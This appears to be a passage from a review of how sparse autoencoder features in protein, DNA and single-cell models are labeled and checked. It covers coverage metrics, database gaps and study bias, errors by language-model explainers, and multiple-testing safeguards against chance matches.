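Papers use at least three counts: how many features have a label, how many concepts on a list have a feature, and how many labels pass a test on new inputs. The first matters to a biologist who sees an unfamiliar feature fire on a protein and wants a label for it. The second matters to someone asking whether a model represents active sites, who wants to know how many of the known kinds have their own feature. The third matters to both, because a label that fails on new proteins won't help either of them.

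### More labels, fewer concepts

These counts can support opposite conclusions, as they do for *RumiFold*, the language model adapted to fold proteins. RumiFold takes the output of an ESMC protein model, predicts the fold, and stores numbers for each residue that it uses later when answering questions. Its developers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on those numbers, both before and after teaching the model to predict protein functions, and trained other SAEs on the original ESMC output.

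The features were compared with Swiss-Prot records for 100,000 proteins, using 562 concepts that apply to single residues and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins. A feature got a label only if it predicted a concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did.

| SAE trained on | Features with a label | Domains and motifs with a feature (of 179) | Binding sites with a feature (of 141) | Active sites with a feature (of 69) |
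|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC output | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold before function training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold after function training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Untrained dictionary | 1.1% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The SAE for the ESMC output has the most labeled features, but it has features for only 61 of the 389 concepts in the table, compared with 118 after function training. Most of its labeled features detect protein families, which raises the share of features with labels without covering more sites. A smaller majority of the labeled RumiFold features detect a family or domain, by firing on a few residues of each member. About one in a hundred detects a particular kind of residue, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 = 0.96) or the cysteines in disulfide bonds (0.75).

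The size of the dictionary also affects the share. Biohub explains that a small dictionary might have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one might have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. If the database had only the term "metal binding", the larger dictionary could have three labeled features instead of one and still cover only one concept.

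Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, warn that SAE features often capture only part of a concept or merge several concepts. A feature that captures part of a concept can still match the database term for the whole concept, especially under a rule that counts recall by domain. A feature that merges several concepts may match no term, even if the database has one for each of them.

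### From 93% to 6% with the same features

Coverage figures depend even more on the standard for a match:

| Model | Standard for a label | Features that met it |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (Simon and Zou) | F1 above 0.5 with a Swiss-Prot concept on both halves of the data | Under 20% |
| RumiFold | Predicts a Swiss-Prot concept better than an untrained dictionary does | 13.7% |
| Geneformer (Kendiukhov) | Top 20 genes overlap significantly with at least one gene set | 52.4% |
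| ESM-2 (*Geometric Annotations*) | An InterPro record predicts the active residues better than chance | 42–68%, depending on the layer |
| ESM-2 (*Geometric Annotations*) | Local shape predicts the active residues better than chance | 84–94%, depending on the layer |
| ESMC (Biohub) | Has a description | 100% |

The figure of under 20% is presumably an average across layers, since about 25% matched in the best one.

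All three ESM-2 figures come from the same small version of the model and SAEs with the same number of features, so the gap between them is mostly due to the labeling tools and the standards for accepting a label. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, a label counts if it predicts a feature's active residues significantly better than it predicts the same number of residues placed at random in the same proteins. This test is easy to pass. In layer 4, position along the chain was enough to label 79% of features, without any information about what the residues do.

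Local shape labeled 92.8% of the features in that layer. But when the researchers tested its predictions on new proteins, only 18.3% of those labeled features had a PR-AUC above 0.3, and 6.1% had one above 0.6. Counting only labels that pass these thresholds lowers the share of the layer's features that local shape labels to about 17% or 6%.

The 100% for ESMC isn't based on any such standard, and it covers only the one SAE whose features Biohub's agents described. For one layer in each of three ESMC models, Biohub released SAEs with five dictionary sizes and six settings for how many features can be active at once, 90 in total. There are also SAEs for all the other layers.

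Simon and Zou tested Claude's descriptions and found a median correlation of 0.72, so about half of the descriptions would pass a cutoff of 0.72. But they left out features that fire strongly on too few proteins, and those features still count in the total used for the Swiss-Prot percentage, so the comparison favors Claude. Explainers probably cover more of ESM-2 than Swiss-Prot terms do, but "100% against 20%" greatly overstates the difference.

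### When a correct firing counts as an error

Some features have no database label because the database is incomplete. Consider a feature that fires on every copy of a motif and on nothing else, and suppose Swiss-Prot records a share s of those copies. The feature fires on every recorded copy, so its recall is 1. But only a share s of its firings fall on a recorded copy, so its precision is s, and

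F1 = 2s / (1 + s)

If Swiss-Prot records half of the copies, this perfect feature scores 0.67. If it records a quarter, the feature scores 0.40 and gets no label with a cutoff of 0.5. Even a perfect feature passes only if the database records more than a third of the copies.

*RumiFold* also treats a missing record as a negative, and describes its label scores as lower bounds for that reason. This is correct if the feature fires on the unrecorded copies, but the score is too high if it doesn't. For example, a feature that fires on the 50 recorded copies of a motif and misses 50 unrecorded ones would score 1.0, although its true recall is 0.5 and its true F1 is 0.67. This could easily happen, because curators often extend a record from one protein to others with similar sequences. That leaves out the unusual copies, which a feature might also miss.

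Simon and Zou found that some apparent errors came from gaps in Swiss-Prot. One feature fires on a single conserved amino acid in the Nudix box, and all but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix record. In the remaining protein, the region around that amino acid closely resembled the recorded Nudix boxes, and the protein's InterPro entry mentions a Nudix motif.

Another feature fires on a stretch of about 80 amino acids in peptidase S1 domains, which belong to a large family of enzymes that cut proteins. It also fired on a protein with no such domain annotated in Swiss-Prot, but InterPro again confirmed that the domain was there.

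In a public review of the preprint on PREreview, reviewers asked why the Nudix protein had no annotation. Biologists usually annotate a protein by running BLAST, which finds proteins with similar sequences, and comparing their records. The reviewers asked whether BLAST had failed on this protein, and whether TrEMBL, the part of UniProt annotated by software, already had the label. They thought the feature would be especially useful if neither BLAST nor TrEMBL suggested a label.

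The InterPro check partly answers them. InterPro's member databases find motifs and domains mainly by comparing a protein's sequence with models of known families, so ordinary sequence methods had apparently already found both. The features exposed gaps in Swiss-Prot but nothing that existing tools had missed. Finding those gaps still helps Swiss-Prot's curators, and it shows that some of a feature's false positives should count as correct.

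However, two selected cases don't show how many apparent false positives are due to missing records. The share could be small. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed apparent false positives for viral DNA and found that only about 7% were likely viral.

Sequence search fails for some proteins. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* compares BLAST with ESMC features on 974 microbial enzymes, and BLAST found no match for 123 (12.6%). For those 123, a classifier that used the features had the correct enzyme subclass among its top five guesses 62.1% of the time. But BLAST searched only the 3,894 enzymes in the training set. A search of all of UniProt would probably have matched many of the 123, leaving features as the only source of a suggestion for fewer than 12.6% of the enzymes.

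### Which proteins have records

The gaps depend on what biologists have studied. They have studied humans, mice, yeast and *E. coli* far more than most other organisms. Even among human genes, a few, such as the cancer gene TP53, are the subject of thousands of papers, while many others have hardly any. As a result, databases describe well-studied genes and proteins in much more detail, which is called study bias.

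According to the ESMC enzyme study, fewer than 300,000 of the estimated 10¹² to 10¹⁴ microbial proteins on Earth have a curated enzyme classification, which is at most 3 in 10 million. Records of short motifs are also scarce. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports only about 350 in the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database as of 2025. Adding one is laborious because biologists must find regions of different proteins that share a function and then align them. According to the same paper, software trained on such collections is biased toward the motifs they already contain.

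Even proteins with an annotated function often have no labels for individual residues. Of the 190,115 proteins in RumiFold's function training set, 94% have some annotation of what the protein does, but only 33% have a label for any particular residue, and 14% have a recorded active site. Many proteins aren't enzymes and have no active site, so only part of this gap is missing data. Still, the shortage of residue labels makes a feature for a protein family much easier to label than a feature for a kind of residue, which may help explain why so many labeled features detect families.

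These numbers measure how sparse the records are, not how much study bias affects feature labels. To measure that, researchers could group features by how many papers discuss the proteins that activate them, then compare the share of labeled features in each group. None of the coverage figures above are broken down this way.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* argues that interpretability tools are especially well suited to biology because researchers can check their findings against curated pathway databases and decades of experiments. Language models often have no comparable reference. The argument is good for well-studied genes, but the databases may contain little about obscure ones.

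### Whether explainers inherit the bias

A language model explainer could pick up study bias from its examples. Simon and Zou, like Biohub, took their example proteins from Swiss-Prot, so their explainers received only proteins that curators had chosen to review. A feature that fires mainly on proteins from unstudied microbes would have few strong examples in Swiss-Prot, and Simon and Zou's rule about rare features might have excluded it before it reached Claude.

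The explainer also relies on what people have written. It receives longer records for well-studied proteins, and its training data probably contained much more about them. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* makes the general point that language model descriptions depend on existing literature about the proteins. Claude and GPT models also become much less accurate on single-cell tasks when gene names are hidden, which is consistent with this dependence. Explainers therefore probably inherit much of the bias, but this evidence is indirect. A direct test would compare the accuracy of descriptions for features that fire on famous protein families with the accuracy for features that fire just as consistently on obscure ones.

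Tools that compute a pattern should depend less on the literature. The geometric study tested this on 50,000 families of metagenomic proteins. The sequences of these proteins come from DNA that researchers collected from the environment, often without identifying the organism, and most of the proteins have no useful database records. 91% of the features in layer 6 of ESM-2 fired on at least some of them.

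The researchers had trained classifiers on Swiss-Prot proteins to predict each feature's activity from local shape, and they applied these classifiers to the new families without retraining. In layer 6, at least one feature had a PR-AUC above 0.5 in 16% of the families, compared with only 5% in layer 2. For example, a feature for two regions of twisted beta-sheet joined by a turn had a PR-AUC of 0.62 on Swiss-Prot proteins and averaged 0.73 on six metagenomic families.

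A label like this can be assigned to a protein nobody has studied, as long as a structure is available. The researchers used predicted structures, which were less reliable for metagenomic proteins than for those in Swiss-Prot. The method also only partly avoids study bias, because they trained the classifiers on Swiss-Prot. However, they took at most one protein from each group of similar sequences, which kept large families from dominating the training data.

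### A viral sequence in the reference databases

*Decode-gLM* shows why it can be worth including concepts that a model isn't supposed to have learned. It identified more than 100 kinds of annotation in SAE features from Nucleotide Transformer, across several layers and model sizes. One was the CMV enhancer, the viral sequence that exposed contamination in the reference databases.

The researchers also examined a randomly initialized version of the model and confirmed that the real model had learned its features during training. The contamination may have come from laboratory DNA, since biologists often use the CMV enhancer to switch on genes in engineered cells.

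This discovery depended on which annotations the researchers had included. If they had matched the features only against human genes and regulatory regions, the CMV feature would have had no suitable term and would probably have gone unlabeled, like many others. Covering a few unlikely concepts can therefore be more valuable for an audit than labeling a higher percentage of features.

*Decode-gLM* also describes a way to group related features by training a second SAE on the directions the first one found. One of the new features was more abstract and related to several HIV annotations. This grouping could help when a dictionary splits one concept across several features, although someone still has to name the group.

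### Patterns that nobody has named

The four fifths of ESM-2's features without a Swiss-Prot label are at best a place to look for new biology. One of them represents the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure biologists already knew. Others may be fragments, mixtures or noise.

If a pattern is new, matching it against a database can only show that none of the available terms fit. A motif finder or a shape classifier can still predict where else the feature should fire, but neither can identify the pattern's biological function.

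A language model can describe a new pattern by combining familiar terms, and can suggest a function for it. However, it cannot reliably tell from examples that the pattern is new, and may choose the nearest familiar name. An explainer biased toward amino-acid identity, for example, might produce only the label "fires on glycine". A tool's formal description is therefore a safer starting point for a new pattern, and the language model's suggestion is a hypothesis to test.

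Finding a known pattern in an unfamiliar protein is easier. In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, an interview about ESMC, Sal Candido of Biohub says an AI agent can make "pretty good" predictions about an uncharacterized protein from the descriptions of its active features. Candido gives no accuracy figures.

The ESMC enzyme study reports figures for a related task, though it used the features' activity, not their descriptions. For each of 60 enzyme subclasses, the researchers removed the subclass from a classifier's training data, then had the classifier assign the removed enzymes to one of seven broad classes. It was right 47.7% of the time with ESMC features, compared with 26.6% for a classifier that used three-letter pieces of the sequence and 14.3% for random guessing. The features evidently carry information that applies beyond the subclasses used to train the classifier. But the removed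 enzymes came from Swiss-Prot, and ESMC may well have trained on them or on close relatives, so a protein with unknown chemistry would be a harder test.

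## False labels: invented descriptions and chance matches

Labeling more features also creates more chances to mislabel them. GPT-5 described one feature in Llama 3.1 as firing on "third-person singular present-tense verbs" that end in "-s". In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this description by having a language model write a text to fit it. The feature's activity was 0 on the resulting text, about an analyst who checks figures, signs a report and sends it to the finance team. A text with film titles such as "She Hates Paris" raised the activity to 12.44, about four times the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded for the feature.

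"Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so GPT-5's description probably fit the examples it received. The mistake was to treat something those examples had in common as a general rule. Checking the description against the same examples would not have revealed this mistake.

The replacement description, film titles that contain "Hates", may be too narrow. All the titles in the test text contained the word, so the result doesn't show whether the feature would also fire on an ordinary sentence such as "she hates Paris".

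He et al. used tests like this one to train an explainer that, as in *SAEVerbalizer*, receives a feature's direction instead of examples. The explainer writes several descriptions of a feature, and another language model writes texts to fit each one. A description's score is the highest activity among its texts, and training favors high-scoring descriptions over plausible ones that score low. In two layers of Llama 3.1, generative accuracy (the share of texts written from a description that activate the feature) was 54% and 47% for GPT-5's descriptions and 58% and 52% for the trained explainer's. The feedback helps, but more than 40% of the texts still don't activate the feature. The score also doesn't penalize narrow descriptions, because a single text that strongly activates the feature is enough for a high score.

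### Checking 17 protein labels

Designing a protein to match a label is much harder than writing a sentence to match one, so researchers usually check protein labels against existing proteins. Jedryszek and Crook did this for Boltz-1. They sampled features that fire fairly rarely in the middle layer of the model's 48-layer trunk, and 141 of them had activity suitable for testing.

The odd-one-out test came first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received five protein fragments, each 33 residues long, with some residues highlighted. The feature being tested fired on the highlighted residues in four of the fragments, and Claude had to find the fifth. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Claude reached 50% accuracy on 17 of the 141 features.

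Each fragment came with the protein's name and up to five nearby Swiss-Prot annotations, so Claude could have used information about function, but it seems to have relied on the amino acids. Over all 5,640 trials, Claude's accuracy was 0.343, compared with 0.363 for the rule that used only amino-acid composition. Of the 17 features that passed with Claude, 16 also passed with the rule. In the 150 trials where the odd fragment's most common highlighted amino acid was the same as in the other four, Claude's accuracy was 0.153, no better than guessing.

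A badly designed test can also make good features look meaningless. Jedryszek and Crook first limited Claude's answers to 16 tokens, and Claude scored 0.17 on 20 features already known to detect single amino acids. With 512 tokens, it scored 0.97. If they hadn't tested those known features, they might have concluded that nothing in the layer was interpretable.

In a separate step, Claude wrote the descriptions whose claims about amino acids all held, while only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context did. These are some of the context results:

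| Claim about context | Enrichment | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histidine in the His-Arg-Asp motif | 114 | 68–178 | Holds |
| Cysteine or histidine that binds zinc (strongest case) | 13.0 | 9.2–18.1 | Holds |
| Glycine in loops | 1.13 | 1.07–1.19 | Holds |
| Proline at structural boundaries | 0.94 | 0.92–0.95 | Fails |
| Leucine or isoleucine at the end of a helix | 0.77 | 0.51–1.06 | Fails |
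| Aromatic residue near a signal peptide | 1.91 | 0.90–3.01 | Fails |
| Tyrosine at the edge of a disordered region | 1.29 | 0.27–2.76 | Fails |
| Glutamate at the start of a helix | 1.95 | 0.70–3.47 | Fails |

Enrichment is the share of the feature's firings that occur in the named context, divided by the share of comparable residues that occur there. A claim held if the whole interval was above 1.

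The comparison depends heavily on which residues are treated as comparable. The feature for the kinase motif fired on 17 residues, all histidines, and nine of those were in the motif. The data contained 196,175 residues, including about 4,940 histidines, 23 of which were in the motif.

Compared with all residues: (9 / 17) / (23 / 196,175) = 4,516

Compared with histidines: (9 / 17) / (23 / 4,940) = 114

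The first figure is 40 times higher only because the feature fires on histidines, which the amino-acid claim already covers. Comparing with histidines, a residue-matched background, tests only what the context adds.

This choice reversed the result for the proline feature. The claim about "structural boundaries" passed when the comparison was with all residues but failed when it was with other prolines. The feature fires on 86.5% of all prolines, so it is a proline detector, and Claude added the "structural boundaries". The glycine claim passed both comparisons, but an enrichment of 1.13 is so small that mentioning loops barely improves the label.

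A failed test doesn't always mean that the claim is false. The tyrosine feature fired on four residues in the claimed context, compared with about three expected by chance. The glutamate feature fired on seven, compared with between three and four expected by chance. With so few cases, the tests have low power, meaning they could easily miss a real preference. The intervals for these two features and the aromatic one are compatible with either no enrichment or strong enrichment. The leucine interval is compatible with only a slight enrichment at most, so that claim is probably wrong, and the proline claim is clearly wrong.

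The failures were more common among features that mainly detect an amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook call seven of the 17 features "graded", because they respond at least weakly to many residues of their preferred type. Only two of the six testable context claims for these features held, compared with nine of ten for features that fire only in particular contexts. Claude may tend to add a context when there isn't one. However, these groups are small, and the researchers defined them after looking at the same features.

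Claude had Swiss-Prot information when it wrote the descriptions, too. It received up to six nearby annotations with each fragment and still wrote context claims that failed, so tool output in the prompt didn't guarantee a correct label. The annotations may have supplied some of the wrong details, since they could include the positions of helices, strands and turns.

The annotations also made the check less independent, because both the hints and many of the answers came from Swiss-Prot. Jedryszek and Crook therefore repeated the tests without the proteins that Claude had seen, and no result changed. In a stricter version, they removed every protein that had supplied any fragment for the feature. This left too little data to test two of the context claims that had passed before, including the one about the kinase motif, and made the result for a third too uncertain to count.

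### Gene lists with nothing in common

An explainer should decline to label a feature whose examples have nothing in common. Hu and colleagues tested this with gene lists similar to those that researchers extract from features of single-cell models. They asked five language models to name the function that each list shared and to give a confidence from 0 to 1, where 0 meant that the model declined to name the list. The paper appeared in *Nature Methods* in January 2025, but the models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2) date from 2022 and 2023.

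GPT-4 named 1,000 gene lists from the Gene Ontology. In 60.3% of cases, the name it gave was closer in meaning to the correct term than to at least 95% of the catalog's 11,943 terms. In another 13.1%, the name matched a broader concept, which gives the 73% agreement that Hu and colleagues report. This standard is fairly loose, because nearly 600 terms fall in the closest 5%. "DNA damage response and repair" counted as a close match for "response to X-ray". A broader match could lose most of the detail, as when GPT-4 chose "lipid metabolism and trafficking" for genes that restrain the breakdown of one kind of fat.

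GPT-4 declined to name 87% of random lists. An enrichment test found no significant term for 73% of them, so GPT-4 gave fewer false labels than the test did. The other four language models often named random lists with some confidence.

For the enrichment test, Hu and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction with a 5% limit, which should allow a significant term for at most about 5% of lists with no real matches. It did so for 27%, which is surprisingly poor. Gene sets overlap heavily, which can weaken the guarantee, and the test may also have used an unsuitable background list of genes.

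Hu and colleagues also mixed genes from one process with an equal number of random genes. Enrichment nearly always found a significant term for these mixtures, while GPT-4's confidence ratings were lower. Half of each list came from one process, so a significant term could well have been correct, though Hu and colleagues treat the result as another sign that enrichment is less cautious than GPT-4.

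The two methods also differed on 300 gene clusters from experiments. Enrichment named 229 and GPT-4 named 135. Many of those names fitted only a few of the cluster's genes, or also fitted many genes outside it. Hu and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of genes shared by the cluster and the named function, divided by the number in either. When they required an overlap of at least 10%, 33 of the enrichment names and 42 of GPT-4's remained. At 20%, 4 and 21 remained.

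Four scientists then checked 403 sentences that GPT-4 had written to justify its names. They verified everything in 354 of them (88%). Another 15 sentences gave a gene the wrong kind of function, and 34 contained speculation. A separate GPT-4 system added citations to the sentences, but the titles and abstracts of 22% of the cited papers didn't support the text.

Newer tests suggest that language models can't be relied on to decline. Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o for up to five functions for each of 4,146 gene sets, then replaced more and more of the genes with random ones. Even when every gene was random, GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. It also still proposed at least 99% of the maximum number of functions. Their own statistical test was much more sensitive to the random genes. It accepted 83.2% of the proposals for the original sets, 43.2% when half of the genes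 were random and 6.4% when all of them were.

The prompts may explain why GPT-4 declined to answer in 87% of cases while GPT-4o almost never did, since asking for up to five functions encourages a model to give at least one. A fair comparison would give both models the same instructions.

Newer models don't necessarily hallucinate less. In *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), a test of knowledge about genes, GPT-5 scored higher overall than GPT-4o (61.9 against 56.1), but GPT-4o was the most resistant to hallucination of the leading models. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models may do better.

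A model's names for gene sets can also match the correct ones better for reasons that have little to do with biology. *Gene-R1* (2025) compares a small model trained to name gene sets with GPT-4, GPT-4o and two OpenAI reasoning models. The trained model scored 78% to 193% higher than the reasoning models on word overlap with the correct names. But its names were only 3% to 8% more similar in meaning to the correct ones than the GPT models' names were, so much of what it learned was probably the catalog's phrasing.

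### Four million chances for a match

Domain tools can also give a label to a feature that detects nothing in particular. Simon and Zou compared 10,240 features with 433 concepts in each layer of ESM-2:

10,240 × 433 = 4,433,920 pairs

If none of the features were related to the concepts, and a researcher accepted every pair that passed a test at the usual 5% level, about 220,000 pairs would pass. Each feature would have an average of 22 false labels.

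Simon and Zou avoided most of this problem by requiring an F1 above 0.5 on both halves of their data. An unrelated feature would rarely reach that score for a rare concept, and a chance match in one set of proteins usually doesn't repeat in another. But testing twice isn't enough if the threshold is loose. With a 5% test on both halves, about 11,000 of the 220,000 chance matches from the first half would also pass on the second.

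The Benjamini–Hochberg correction solves this with a much stricter cutoff. Suppose 2,500 of the 4.4 million pairs are real matches that are extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The correction would accept them along with about 130 false ones, or 5% of all accepted pairs. The cutoff for a single pair would be about 0.00003 instead of 0.05.

The 5% limit applies to pairs, so the share of features with false labels could be higher. If 5% of Kendiukhov's 336,067 significant pairs for Geneformer are false, there are about 16,800 false pairs. They would do little harm if they all belonged to features that also had real matches. But if each were the only match for a different feature, more than a third of the 43,241 labeled features would be falsely labeled.

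Correction also doesn't remove matches that are real but tiny. Suppose a feature fires on 11% of 50,000 proteins with some property and on 10% of 50,000 proteins without it. The probability of a difference that large by chance is well under one in a million, but the property would be almost useless as a label. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) therefore adds a minimum effect size. After a correction with a limit of 0.1% instead of 5%, it keeps a feature only if the logarithm of its odds ratio is above 1 and it fires on at least 5% of the proteins of interest. In the example, that logarithm is about 0.1, so the feature would get no label.

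In the same paper, the researchers also discarded features that fire mostly within two residues of the end of a disordered region. They had cut these regions out of whole proteins, and such features probably respond to the cut. Neither a statistical correction nor an effect size would reveal this, because the pattern is strong and consistent.

Another safeguard is to shuffle the annotations among the proteins at random, repeat the entire procedure and count the matches. If the real annotations give 2,500 matches and the shuffled ones give 50, about 2% of the real matches are probably due to chance. This method accounts for every choice in the procedure, including trying several thresholds and keeping the best. The shuffling should keep each annotated stretch whole, because scattering a domain's residues across many proteins makes chance matches unrealistically rare. When Jedryszek and Crook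 scored Boltz-1 features against 15 concepts, they subtracted the result for shuffled labels from each F1.

The untrained dictionary in *RumiFold* serves a similar purpose. Its share of labeled features was about one twelfth of the trained dictionary's. Even random directions in a trained protein model can carry some real information, so this ratio doesn't mean that one in twelve of the trained dictionary's labels is false.

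### Short motifs turn up everywhere

Short DNA patterns often match by chance, even when a researcher tests only one. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six bases. If all four bases are equally common and independent, an exact six-base motif appears about 1,000,000 / 4,096 = 244 times per million bases on one strand, or about 490 times on both. (A motif that reads the same on both strands appears at only 244 places.) If the search also allows one mismatched base, 19 sequences fit instead of one, and the count on both strands rises to about 9,300, or one every 108 bases.

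Suppose a researcher collects the 20 sequences that most strongly activate a feature, each 1,000 bases long. About eight of them would contain an exact copy of a given six-base motif by chance. A ten-base motif would be much stronger evidence, since an exact copy appears by chance only about twice per million bases. Motif scanners use weighted scores instead of exact matches, but a short or loose motif will still often match by chance.

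Chance matches are a bigger problem in real DNA because the bases aren't equally common or independent. Zhou and colleagues tested five methods that highlight the bases behind DNA models' predictions. On one of the models, the bases highlighted for the proteins SP1 and TBP almost never coincided with the real binding sites. SP1 binds DNA rich in G and C, and TBP binds DNA rich in A and T, so the methods had probably picked up the DNA's general composition. Zhou and colleagues point out that convincing individual examples were still easy to find.

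### Safeguards that researchers skip

The standard corrections are decades old, but many biologists don't apply them. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, examined 186 research articles. In 95% of the analyses that tested for overlap with gene sets, the researchers used an unsuitable background list or didn't describe one. In 43% of the analyses, they didn't correct for multiple tests. An unsuitable background can make a chance overlap look significant, as in the earlier example of a model that takes only 2,000 genes as input.

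*Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis* describes a line of research with this kind of problem. MicroRNAs are short RNA molecules that reduce the activity of other genes. The usual method predicts which genes a group of microRNAs affects, then runs an enrichment test on those genes, which invariably produces many significant terms. The paper found 40 published studies that used the method, and 26 mentioned the results in their abstracts. Several discussed a few appealing terms, so their readers probably didn't realize that hundreds of others were equally enriched. Someone who picks the most interesting of a feature's many database matches can make the same mistake.

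### Which errors are easier to catch

Chance matches are easier to catch than invented descriptions because a researcher can estimate how many to expect by shuffling the labels and repeating the search. This takes only computing time and doesn't require understanding the biology.

A match can pass every statistical check and still have a misleading name. One of Hu and colleagues' clusters contained 16 proteins, many of them connected with the system that marks proteins for destruction. Its most significant enrichment term was "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion". The cluster contained three of the five genes under that term. In a genome of 20,000 genes, the probability of such an overlap by chance is about four in a billion, so no statistical correction would remove the match. GPT-4's name for the cluster, "regulation of cullin–RING ubiquitin ligase (CRL) complexes", was much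 more useful.

Passing a test for chance also doesn't show that the model uses a feature as its label suggests. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers labeled features of Pythia models with the next word that was most overrepresented where the feature fired. Their test rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless features, such as random directions, but the sample was small enough that a test that accepted 15% of such features could also have rejected all 16. They then removed 405 of the most strongly enriched features one at a time. In 45% of cases, this harmed predictions of the labeled word significantly more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% for matched controls. The labels carried real information, but more than half lacked support as claims about what the feature does.

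Interventions can also produce chance results. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that neither interventions nor scores for descriptions control the share of false discoveries when researchers test thousands of features. If someone removed each of Geneformer's 82,525 features and accepted every effect that was significant at the 5% level, more than 4,000 could pass by chance.

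There is no comparable way to calculate how many invented descriptions to expect. *DECODE* (2026) notes that SAE features have no correct explanation on record, and that researchers usually inspect only about a hundred by hand. If they found five false labels in a sample of 100 from a dictionary of 16,384 features, they could estimate that between 2% and 11% of all the labels were false, but they wouldn't know which ones, apart from those five.

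*DECODE* also reports that different explainers often give contradictory descriptions of the same feature. Comparing descriptions is therefore an easy way to catch some false labels, because two contradictory descriptions can't both be right. Agreement is less informative, since two explainers may both describe the amino acid and miss the context.

The most reliable way to catch an invented description is to test it on inputs where it and a simpler description make different predictions. One sentence with other verbs was enough for the "Hates" feature, while the proline feature required a comparison with other prolines. Checking claims against databases, as Wang and colleagues did with GeneAgent, can catch statements that contradict the records, but the proline claim contradicted none, because prolines do occur at structural boundaries. Only the feature's activity showed that the boundaries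 were irrelevant.

Four of the Boltz-1 descriptions contained statements that Jedryszek and Crook couldn't score, most often about membrane-spanning regions. Swiss-Prot records those regions, so adding them to the annotation set would make several of the statements testable.
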